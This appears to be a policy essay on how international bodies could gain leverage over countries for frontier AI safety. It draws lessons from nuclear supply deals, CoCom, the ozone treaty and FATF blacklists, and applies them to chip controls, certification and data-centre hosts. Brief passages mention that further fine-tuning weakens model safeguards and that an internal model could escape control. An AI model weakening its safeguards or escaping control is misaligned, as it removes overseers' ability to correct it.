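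The exception gave inspectors access to reactors they had never seen. But it also showed that an important country could reject the group's main condition for 16 years and then have it waived. China soon went ahead with selling two more reactors to Pakistan, another country outside the NPT, claiming that an older agreement covered them. If the United States or China waived an AI condition for a favoured partner, it would invite the other to make an exception for a partner of its own.

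#### The Emirati and Saudi agreements

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates signed a nuclear agreement with the United States in which it gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory and accepted the Additional Protocol. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, describes this as the first deal to meet what supporters call the "Gold Standard". Taiwan's agreement was the second, but the State Department almost immediately distanced itself from the term. Washington's 2014 agreement with Vietnam contained no binding commitment to give up enrichment or reprocessing.

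Saudi Arabia, which wants to keep the option of enriching uranium, resisted the Emirati terms for years. In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia said they had finished negotiating a civil nuclear agreement. The White House promised "strong nonproliferation standards" but did not say that Saudi Arabia had agreed to give up enrichment.

Saudi Arabia had more bargaining power because it could buy reactors from Russia or China. Gibbons describes this danger, where suppliers that care less about proliferation offer better technology or easier terms. Egypt is building its first nuclear power station with Russia and has not accepted the Additional Protocol.

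A weaker deal for one buyer can also undo an earlier one. Under the UAE's agreement, its terms should be no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, and the UAE can ask for new talks if one of them gets better terms. Such a clause reassures a country that accepting a strict condition first will not leave it at a permanent disadvantage. But a supplier that relaxes the condition for a later buyer may have to relax it for the first one too. An AI body could avoid part of this problem by setting one public standard for everyone, though under a single standard the UAE might have had less reason to go first.

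### Electronics licences during the Cold War

Western governments set milder conditions on exports of computers and other advanced electronics. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). A Soviet buyer could get around these controls by ordering an American computer through a company in a neutral country outside CoCom, such as Austria or Sweden.

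The United States could require a licence for each sale to such countries, but this also delayed legitimate business. Under a 1985 amendment to American export law, if a country adopted controls comparable to CoCom's, the Commerce Department would treat exports to it like exports to a member. By the early 1990s, the places with this status included Austria, Finland, Hong Kong, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland. Their importers needed fewer individual licences and got American equipment faster.

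The arrangement let neutral governments cooperate without effectively joining a Western alliance. It also gave the United States a benefit it could easily offer and withdraw, since officials could require licences again for the next shipment without having to recover anything already delivered. A threat to add paperwork is also more believable than a threat to cut off a country completely.

The number of countries that qualified doesn't show how well they enforced their controls. CoCom's own members sometimes failed to enforce theirs. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers, and the other members found out only years later.

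A government could use the same method for AI by waiving chip licences for countries that report serious incidents and test models before their ministries use them. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was similar, but it would have rewarded export controls and security measures, which directly protected American technology, as the CoCom controls had. A testing office in Nairobi or Riyadh benefits the exporting country less, so officials would probably be less patient with a partner that enforced the condition badly, or less interested in setting it.

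### AI proposals built on the nuclear bargain

#### An international AI agency and a chips agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency with the same double mandate as the IAEA. It would write safety standards for frontier AI and monitor whether countries and developers follow them, and it would also help members get access to AI and its benefits. The agency would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes and the international AI summits, starting with joint tests and perhaps eventually inspecting data centres.

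The agency would get its leverage from a second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement. Countries that make advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them would promise not to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant with its standards. A country that later complied could start buying again.

Belfield thinks chips suit this purpose because few companies can make them. Each of the sensitive nuclear products on the suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have between one and three. The best AI chips are also fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the controls would leave almost all electronics unaffected. Stockpiling the chips wouldn't help buyers much either, because newer ones soon make them uncompetitive.

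The agreement would begin with a unique number for each chip and a register of who owns it. Auditors would check the register at random. Later, an inspector could send a chip a coded message and time the reply, which gives a rough limit on how far away the chip is. Chips could also later have a feature called remote enforcement, which would slow or stop them unless a digital permission was regularly renewed.

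Remote enforcement would greatly change the bargain, because a provider could switch off chips it had already exported, which otherwise nobody can take back. Many buyers would refuse it for that reason. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down from abroad, which the company denied. A buyer might accept the feature more readily if several governments had to agree before anyone could use it.

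#### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a package of three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and prevent non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, mainly through export controls on chips, cloud computing and dangerous model weights. The benefits could include cheap access to models, computing capacity, training or cash, and O'Keefe wants recipient countries to help choose them.

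Members would turn the agreed standards into national law. The organisation's experts and other members would review the results, and powerful members could add their own intelligence. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

Other members would hesitate to expel a country over a late incident report, so that threat has a low probability (p) of being carried out. The agency stopped a few of its projects in Iran and continued most of them, which suggests matching the penalty to the breach. The organisation could first withhold a member's next allocation of computing time and reserve expulsion for serious breaches, such as secretly training a dangerous model.

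#### Sharing benefits as a bargain

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares many possible arrangements rather than proposing a single institution. It divides what countries could share into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money earned from AI. A provider could make any of these conditional on safety standards, so that a country that ignored the standards while others complied would lose something.

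Conditions could also harm the recipient. A country that plans its health service around promised computing power is worse off than before if the provider breaks the promise. Requiring the country to use only the provider's cloud, or forbidding it to build competing models, would keep it dependent. An AI body could reduce the first danger by promising a notice period before any cut in computing power, though this would weaken the threat of a cut.

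Benefit-sharing can be unconditional. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafts a treaty that would ban any model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. A separate article of the treaty commits the parties to work together to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally, but doesn't make a country's share depend on its compliance.

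| Proposal | What it supplies | What it demands | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Advanced chips, help with access and skills | Regulation and monitoring of frontier training | New chip exports; perhaps the use of installed chips |
| O'Keefe | Models, computing capacity, training or cash | Safety rules at home, benefit-sharing, controls on exports | Membership, and with it frontier hardware and software |
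| Dennis and colleagues | Resources, access or money | Safety standards, if the parties agree on them | Whatever the provider has not yet handed over |
| Miotti | An unspecified share of AI's benefits | A cap on training | Nothing specified |

Belfield's plan would probably give a body the most leverage, because advanced chips are the hardest to replace. It also depends most on the United States and its allies acting together for years. Belfield expects China to stay outside at first, and O'Keefe warns that his scheme may have to compete with Chinese help that comes with fewer conditions. If China learned to make comparable chips in large numbers, a country that disliked the agency's terms could buy from China instead, as India turned to France for nuclear fuel.

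### Chips, weights and uranium

#### What inspectors could count

Chips resemble nuclear material in some useful ways. They are physical objects, a large training run needs a great many of them, and the data centre that houses them uses enough electricity to be hard to hide. But O'Keefe considers the comparison imperfect, because AI chips have far more harmless uses than weapons-grade uranium. Such uranium in a warehouse is suspicious in itself, while inspectors who find 10,000 AI chips still have to find out what the chips are being used for.

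The size of the loss that inspectors must detect also changes over time. At the speed assumed earlier, nearly 32,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in three months. If 1% of the chips in a register of one million went missing, those 10,000 chips could finish the same run in about ten months, so a 1% error already matters. The quantity of plutonium needed for a bomb stays much the same over decades, but training a model to a given level keeps getting cheaper. At the rate cited earlier, the same result would in four years cost as much as 320 of the original chips do now, and inspectors would have to notice a much smaller loss.

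Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made huge data centres unnecessary. The plan may therefore work better for the most capable models of a given year than for models at any fixed level of danger.

The accounting method does not work at all for model weights. It can reveal a theft of plutonium because the closing stock is lower than it should be, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so the records still balance. An inspector could check who has had access to the file and whether its owner protects it properly, but could never show that no other copy exists.

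Nuclear fuel gives its supplier lasting leverage over the buyer, because a reactor needs more every year or two. Chips wear out and become outdated more slowly, and model weights never run out. A hosted model is more like fuel, because the user depends on the provider for every answer.

#### When AI help spreads danger

Fuhrmann's finding has a direct parallel in AI. A body that trains officials to test whether a model can break into a computer network also teaches them how to make it do so. Members can use computing time granted for safety research to train a model instead. A member that receives a model's weights can remove the safeguards, leave the organisation and keep the weights. O'Keefe warns about this last case in particular, and says benefit-sharing must be generous enough to attract states but able to withstand their defection.

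Ho and colleagues describe the same obstacle in their proposal for a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced AI and distribute it to countries that lack it. Because a general-purpose model can be used for harm as well as good, the partnership might have to withhold the most useful systems.

Sharing technology can also encourage a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which helping a lagging country narrows the gap and gives that country a reason to compete. A country three years behind may not think it worth trying to catch up. If shared technology brought it within six months of the leader, it might cut its safety tests to try to get ahead.

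Whether a body's help adds to the danger depends on what the recipient could have got anyway. If a member can download a similar model for free, giving it one makes little difference to safety, but threatening to withhold it also gives the body no leverage. The benefits that would give a body the most leverage, such as advanced chips or a model that finds flaws in power grid software, could also do the most harm if misused.

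Hosted access reduces this problem. A body could let a member's cyber-defence team use such a model on servers outside the country. It could restrict access to named staff, allow them to test only the country's own networks, and log their requests. If the team began probing a neighbour's power grid, the body could close the accounts that day. The team would lose access to the model but would still know about any flaws it had already found.

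## Excluding non-compliant states from trade and finance

A body that owns no chips or models can still have leverage if its members agree not to trade with states that don't meet its standard. Each member withholds access to its own market, and a government that wants to escape the penalty has to find customers and lenders elsewhere. Governments have used this method to protect the ozone layer and to fight money laundering.

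### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Every UN member state has joined.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol forbids parties to trade CFCs with countries that haven't joined. Parties also agreed to stop importing refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs from non-members. A country that wanted to export refrigerators therefore had a reason to join even if it didn't care about the ozone layer. Non-members that could show they were meeting the treaty's limits were exempt, so a country could avoid the trade restrictions by complying without joining.

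The parties considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided this wasn't feasible because it is very hard for customs officers to detect a solvent that has evaporated.

Exclusion hurts a country only if the members' market is large. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it, whereas WAICO needs only three ratifications, from countries of any size. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that once enough countries had joined the Protocol, its trade limits made joining attractive to the rest.

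Because nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, parties seldom had to apply its trade limits, and it is hard to say how much the threat of them helped. Chemical companies such as DuPont could sell the replacements for CFCs, which made compliance much cheaper. A frontier developer that delays a model to test it has no replacement product to sell in the meantime.

#### Extra time and money for developing countries

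China and India stayed out of the original Montreal Protocol. They had done little to damage the ozone layer, and they didn't want to pay for replacement chemicals that Western companies had patented. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kg of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year, but it made no firm promise of money.

In 1990 the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of compliance. For example, if converting a refrigerator factory cost $1.2 million and saved $200,000 in running costs, the Fund would consider paying $1 million. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Richer countries had to stop producing CFCs for most uses by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

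At first the Fund mostly paid for individual projects, but later it signed agreements covering whole industries and paid in instalments. In 1999 it promised China $150 million to close its CFC factories over about a decade, with each year's payment depending on verified cuts in production. China ended nearly all of its declared production in 2007, more than two years early. An AI body could pay for a national testing office in similar instalments, releasing each one after an outside evaluator had repeated a sample of the office's tests.

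Donor countries had obligations too. The amended treaty says that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on whether the promised money and technology arrive. A country that doesn't receive them can notify the other parties, who must consider the matter before starting proceedings against it. This addresses a risk that Dennis and colleagues raised about AI benefit-sharing, that a recipient may take on the burden of meeting a condition and then not receive the benefit.

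The parties also combined help with penalties when a member failed to comply. Russia said in 1995 that it couldn't meet its deadline. The parties supported international funding for Russia while restricting its exports of the chemicals, and donors paid to close the factories that made them. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000. If the parties had expelled Russia instead, its factories would probably have kept running.

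#### The CFC-11 emissions

Audits of declared factories miss illegal ones, which go undeclared. Nuclear inspectors discovered the same weakness in Iraq. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

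The measurements pointed to eastern Asia. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) narrowed the source down in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. The stations recorded pulses of CFC-11 when the wind blew from China, and the researchers used weather models to work out where the gas came from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. The source of the rest remained uncertain because the stations cover only part of the world.

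In July 2018, two months after Montzka's paper, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. Chinese authorities inspected factories and shut down illegal production. Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their pre-2013 level.

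This sequence doesn't prove that monitoring caused the fall, but it is hard to see why else so many factories would have stopped at that moment. No country had to impose trade sanctions. The Chinese government had promised to end production and had an interest in stopping private companies from embarrassing it, and the Fund was still paying China to phase out other ozone-depleting chemicals. Outside monitoring would probably have achieved less if the government had run the factories itself.

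Detection was also slow, as the emissions rose for about five years before anyone published the evidence. That delay is tolerable for the ozone layer, which recovers over decades, but AI developers might release several generations of models in that time.

### Financial blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a group of about 40 members, mostly large economies, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty and can't impose legal penalties, but it publishes 40 recommendations, such as that banks should verify their customers' identities. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have agreed to follow the same standards.

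FATF checks compliance through mutual evaluations, in which experts from other countries and organisations review a country about once a decade. They compare its laws with the recommendations, then visit to judge whether the laws work. A country with too many failing grades has some time to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, FATF can put it on the "grey list" of countries that have promised reforms and are under closer monitoring. The "black list" is for more serious cases. For the worst of these, FATF asks members to take countermeasures such as restricting transactions. It had done so only against Iran and North Korea when the political scientist Julia Morse presented her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*.

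#### How banks do the punishing

Banks have their own reasons to pay attention to the lists, including the risk of fines for weak controls on money laundering. Morse said in her talk that banks paid close to $2 billion in such fines in 2021. A compliance officer who can't investigate every customer uses the customer's country as a sign of risk. A transfer from a grey-listed country may need more documents, arrive later and cost more. If the extra checks cost more than the business brings in, the bank may close the account.

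The local banks that lose business ask their government to comply. Morse describes banking associations lobbying for stricter regulation of their own industry, which companies rarely do. In the Philippines, which receives large sums from citizens working abroad, the companies that transfer this money became important advocates of reform. Cross-border lending there fell only slightly when the country was first listed but dropped sharply when FATF threatened to move it to a harsher list.

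An AI body would need companies to check customers from listed countries, as banks do. Cloud providers, for example, could ask these customers for more evidence of what they planned to train. But banks check customers because regulators fine them if they don't, and cloud providers would need a similar reason.

#### Whether listing speeds legal change

By Morse's (2019) count, about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009, and more than 100 did by 2015. The current listing process began in 2010. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse tested whether the lists explain the change and found that listing led international banks to move money away from listed countries and significantly increased the number of countries with laws criminalising terrorist financing.

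FATF lists countries with poor ratings, and some of them would have improved anyway because they had the most left to do. But the timing supports her account. The September 2001 attacks created strong political pressure to act, yet for most of the following decade governments passed laws with large gaps. The rapid change came only after FATF began the new lists.

Researchers disagree about whether being listed costs countries money. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned the claim that markets punish listed countries. In the later, published version of their analysis, they repeated Morse's test of cross-border bank lending, which had shown a fall of about 14%. Missing data had reduced her sample to ten countries. When they included all the countries with lending data, the estimated fall shrank to between 2% and 3% and was not statistically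 distinguishable from zero. They also found no systematic harm to foreign investment or World Bank aid.

Their explanation is that banks already have better information. A bank may have to check a customer against dozens of lists, and it can buy an up-to-date risk profile of that customer from a specialist company. Governments still change their laws because they believe listing will hurt them. Such a threat could stop working if finance ministries learned that it was mostly empty.

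The Inter-American Development Bank's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates that grey-listing reduces inflows of bank lending and other capital by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion, that is $325–650 million a quarter. The study uses the exact dates of FATF's announcements, which makes it easier to separate the effect of listing from a decline already under way. It doesn't settle the dispute, but it makes it hard to argue that listing does no harm.

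According to the same study, only 40–70% of the lost inflows return after FATF removes a country from the list. This makes the threat of listing a stronger incentive to reform than listing itself, because a government that reforms in time avoids a loss it could only partly reverse later. An AI body that listed countries should therefore give them a clear warning and a realistic deadline before listing them.

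#### Laws without enforcement

Countries have found it easier to pass laws than to apply them. In 2022 FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its 40 recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to act on them effectively.

A field experiment in *Global Shell Games* (2014), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, shows how large the gap between international standards and actual practice can be. The researchers posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms in over 180 countries, asking for help setting up a company whose real owner would be hard to trace. International standards require such firms to identify the owner, but nearly half of those that replied didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in rich countries were more lax than those in tax havens, even though rich countries had led the campaign for the standards.

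The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) could check whether a country had passed a law long before it could tell whether firms obeyed it, and governments focused on passing laws. An AI body that listed every country without a testing law would probably also get countries to pass laws, without ensuring that firms obeyed them. The body could check a regulator's tests by sending it a model with a known flaw and seeing whether the tests found it.

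Governments can also use the new laws against political opponents. The Banker's *FATF standards used to target political opponents, says report* (2024) describes research from RUSI, a British security institute, which found that governments had used financial-crime rules to freeze opponents' bank accounts on invented charges. An AI licensing law could similarly give a government an excuse to close an opposition group's servers or demand the names of its users. Evaluators would need to check whom a regulator had refused a licence, as well as how many models it had tested.

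### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. The design borrows from FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. The organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country had adopted and could enforce them. National regulators would still deal with the companies, so a developer wouldn't have to show its secrets to inspectors from a rival country.

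As one possible standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that countries license three things:

- the development and release of models trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations;
- companies that train with more than a certain amount of compute;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to refuse unlicensed customers and report large training runs.

The numbers are fairly consistent with each other. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100 chips would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ calculations. A developer using a smaller, unlicensed data centre would have to wait longer or split the work between several sites. Trager and colleagues want regulators to watch for this kind of splitting.

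#### Trade as the penalty

Participating countries would ban imports of AI products unless every country in the supply chain had a certificate. They could also refuse to export chips and models to uncertified countries, much as nuclear suppliers refuse buyers without full safeguards. Aviation already works partly in this way. The UN's aviation agency audits how countries supervise their airlines. If American regulators find that a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

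The strongest version of the proposal makes enforcing these trade bans a condition of certification. Normally, countries have to act together to punish a violator, and often nobody does because each would like others to bear the cost. Under this rule, a country that kept trading with a violator would endanger its own certificate, so governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the penalty.

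Exports of chips are much easier to control than imports of AI products. Suppose a company in a certified country sells a washing machine designed with the help of an uncertified model. Inspectors could not detect this by examining the machine, just as they could not tell from a clean circuit board that it had been washed with a CFC solvent. The ozone treaty's parties gave up on controlling trade in such goods, and an AI agreement would probably have to limit its import ban to goods and services that contain or run on an AI model.

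Trager and colleagues support their use of trade by citing *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on treaties. But the clearest successes in the review were treaties whose subject was trade or finance. Exporters want the lower tariffs that a trade treaty can bring, whereas a safety treaty requires companies to accept delays and costs. The review's finding that enforcement provisions may improve treaties in other fields is more relevant, but also more tentative.

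#### The conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit each model above it during training. Development could continue unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk, in which case the developer's government would have to ensure that development paused.

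| | Trager and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders judge | A country's rules and its ability to enforce them | Each model above a compute threshold, and its developer |
| Who judges | A new international organisation | A network of AI safety institutes, with private auditors for some tasks |
| Scope | Civilian AI | Civilian and, ideally, military AI |
| What happens to a dangerous project | The national regulator can refuse or restrict it | The government must ensure that it pauses |
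| What happens to a country that breaks the rules | It loses its certificate and trade with certified countries | The recommended provisions name no penalty |

The conditional treaty is more direct, because an auditor who finds a dangerous model can stop it. But it relies heavily on immature tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Certifying countries avoids some of this difficulty, since the organisation only has to judge whether a regulator does its job. But it also makes the FATF problem more likely, in which regulators look adequate on paper but catch very little.

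The treaty's recommended provisions also do not explain what would happen if a government refused to pause a model. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives, so the treaty could add the trade penalty from the certification scheme. The institutes would then judge the model, and its government could lose access to other countries' markets if it rejected their judgement.

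### Who has to join

A simple model shows why the first members matter so much. In the model, ten countries of equal size each earn 10 units from AI trade with each trading partner, and meeting the standard costs a country 25 units. Members and non-members do not trade with each other.

| Other countries that have joined | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
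| 3 | 30 − 25 = 5 | 60 | Stay out |
| 5 | 50 − 25 = 25 | 40 | Stay out |
| 6 | 60 − 25 = 35 | 30 | Join |
| 9 | 90 − 25 = 65 | 0 | Join |

If trade alone makes joining worthwhile only for a country with at least six partners in the scheme, a tenth country would join but a fourth would not. The scheme therefore has to start with a large group at once. It can also collapse, because if one of seven members leaves, the other six have only five partners each and do better by leaving too. Trager and colleagues warn of such a cascade if a few key markets withdrew from the strongest version of their scheme.

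Countries differ greatly in size, so a few large ones could be enough to make exclusion effective. The United States, the European Union and China together would make exclusion costly for almost any country that sells AI products. A group of small countries would have almost no effect, however many joined. An AI agreement could protect its early members as the ozone treaty did, by postponing the trade bans until countries with, say, two-thirds of the world's AI market had ratified it.

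#### If there are two rival markets

Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would need both the United States and China. The trade penalty needs both because a country excluded from one large market loses much less if it can sell to the other. Making the trade ban nearly automatic would partly compensate for this, but if both markets enforced the same standard, the country would have no good substitute.

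Two certification schemes would be worse for small countries than one. For a Kenyan company to sell to both sides, Kenya's government would have to satisfy two sets of examiners. If the standards conflicted, Kenya would have to choose between them. Each side would also be tempted to certify friendly countries leniently, since any country it rejected might join the other side.

Aviation suggests that rival states can share a safety standard. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the UN aviation agency's minimum standards, and the European Union has a similar rule. Each applies its rule to protect its own passengers and doesn't need to trust other governments' motives. Governments might also agree on tests for whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten every country.

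Export bans would be harder to agree on. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for China's World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) criticise export controls and "technological blockades" as zero-sum policies that weaken countries' willingness to cooperate on safety. They want a framework centred on the UN. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the certification proposal, so it is possible to support international safety standards while opposing present export controls. A first agreement between the rivals might therefore cover only imports, with each side refusing AI services from countries that don't test them.

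### What outsiders could observe

The researchers who found the CFC-11 emissions didn't need China's permission, because the gas crossed the border. Little about AI development is visible in this way. Scholefield and colleagues list several sources that outsiders could use:

- customs and financial records can show where chips have gone;
- satellites and infrared images can help to find large data centres;
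- electricity use can indicate how heavily a data centre is working;
- inspectors can visit, if the country lets them in.

They rank customs and financial records as the most feasible methods, followed by remote sensing, inspections and devices built into the chips. The most feasible methods reveal the least about safety. Even a complete count of a country's chips would not show how they were used. Only an inspection or a report from the operator is likely to show whether anyone tested a model.

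A publicly available model is the closest equivalent to an air sample, because outsiders can test it without the cooperation of the developer's government. A foreign safety institute could send a hosted model thousands of dangerous requests and count how many it answered. It could test an open-weight model even more thoroughly. If the results were much worse than the national regulator had reported, the certifying organisation would have a reason to investigate.

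This method fails for a model that a developer uses only internally. Such a model could still escape control, or thieves could steal its weights. For these risks, the organisation would have to depend on inspections, whistleblowers or the country's own reports. It could make access for inspectors a condition of certification, so that refusing access would endanger the certificate.

### Standards written by someone else

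A country can reasonably object to being excluded for failing to meet a standard it had no part in writing. FATF is the clearest example, because its members wrote the rules and, Morse says, an early, coercive process required other countries to comply whether or not they had helped. She calls the system very unequal. In *Do Things Fall Apart?*, Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024) challenge the assumption that the process for evaluating and punishing countries is infallible, and say that researchers have paid little attention to its politics and biases.

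The objection would be stronger for AI. A country without a frontier AI developer has done nothing to create the risks from frontier models, yet it would have to pay for a regulator to keep its access to AI markets. Its companies would also lose business if expensive certification led foreign customers to prefer suppliers in richer countries.

Money can deal with part of this. The ozone treaty paid developing countries' extra costs and gave them more time to comply. Trager and colleagues suggest that their organisation could monitor companies directly for any government that asked, so that a small country wouldn't need its own specialists. It would be wise to offer this before the trade bans began, because otherwise a country that couldn't afford inspections could lose its markets and then have even less money to pay for them.

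Giving countries a share in decisions is harder. Trager and colleagues propose a board with seats for technical experts, civil society and countries without frontier developers. They would also consider reserving seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for those with the most advanced nuclear technology. The countries leading in AI might not join an organisation in which a hundred others could outvote them.

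The Multilateral Fund has a workable balance of power between developing and richer countries. Its executive committee has seven members from each group. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. From 1990 the treaty's parties applied a similar rule when they voted to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already controlled. Developing countries could therefore block stricter limits as well as budgets they opposed.

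An AI organisation could require each new standard to win a majority of frontier countries and a majority of the rest. The countries bound by a standard would then have approved it as a group, though individual countries could still be outvoted. But if only the United States and China counted as frontier countries, a majority of that group would require both, so either could block any standard.

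## Which frontier developers such leverage could reach

Rewards and penalties improve frontier safety only if they reach the companies that train frontier models. Among the 37 WAICO members that SESEC lists, only China has such companies. Russia also has developers, but models from Sber and Yandex are well behind the leading Chinese models. Russia has had an AI law in force since 1 September 2026, according to Клерк.ру. Several members host large data centres or plan to build them. The others, such as Togo and Dominica, mainly use models trained elsewhere.

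### What each government controls

| Safety practice | China | Data-centre hosts, such as Malaysia | Countries that mainly use models, such as Togo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests before release | Can require them of its developers | Can require them for training on its territory | Can only test what it buys or downloads |
| Checks on data-centre customers | Yes | Yes | Few large data centres to check |
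| Safeguards on adapted open models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procurement rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | From developers, data centres and users | From data centres and users | From users |

A country that only uses models can still make one less safe. For example, its health ministry might download an open-weight model and train it further on medical notes in the local language. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new examples are harmless. A government could require anyone who adapts a model for public use to repeat the safety tests afterwards, and it wouldn't need the original developer's agreement.

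Data-centre hosts stand out because they have computing capacity that Chinese developers need. In remarks to investors that leaked in July, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls*. A company that can't buy enough chips at home can rent them abroad. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that it had either smuggled them into China or used them remotely in Thailand.

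Indonesia already has customers of this kind. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for use by INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, and TikTok has announced a large data centre in the state of Ceará. But a data centre that stores and delivers videos gives a government no leverage over AI training, so the size of a country's data centres is a poor guide to its influence.

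Kazakhstan has the largest ambitions of the three. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) lists a dedicated AI law, the region's most powerful supercomputer and a planned "Data Center Valley" of up to one gigawatt. A gigawatt would power about 700,000 H100s if each needed 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. At the speed assumed earlier, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in four days. Kazakhstan would struggle to fill the site, since American chips may need a licence and Huawei can't meet demand from its Chinese customers. If it succeeded, Kazakhstan could set the conditions under which foreign developers train there, even though it now has no frontier developer of its own.

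### Malaysia's data centres

Malaysia already has much of this capacity. The southern state of Johor, next to Singapore, has become one of Asia's main data-centre sites, and American and Chinese companies use it, including Microsoft and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The most sought-after chips there are Nvidia's. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would also install 3,000 Huawei AI processors as part of a national project to run a DeepSeek model, but her office soon withdrew the remarks about Huawei.

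Malaysia regulates the export of AI chips more strictly than their use. Its AI guidelines of September 2024 are voluntary, and in 2025 the government was drafting an AI bill that it hoped to bring to parliament the following year. Since July 2025, anyone exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips from Malaysia has needed a permit and had to give 30 days' notice. The rule followed American concern that such chips were reaching China through Malaysia, but it doesn't stop a Chinese company from using them in Malaysia.

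According to the Wall Street Journal, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with 60 hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, where they trained their model before taking the results home.

If each server had eight chips as fast as an H100, the company had 2,400 chips. It could have performed 10²⁴ calculations, the licensing threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested, in about 12 days, but a frontier run of 10²⁶ would have taken over three years. Customers of this size are therefore worth knowing about, but they can't build the most capable models.

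An AI body could ask Malaysia to make data-centre operators find out who is behind any rental of more than 1,000 chips and report large training runs to a regulator. It could also make the harder request that Malaysia let no model weights leave the country until the customer has handed over the results of dangerous-capability tests. Malaysia would need staff who could judge those results, and WAICO or the testing network could help train them.

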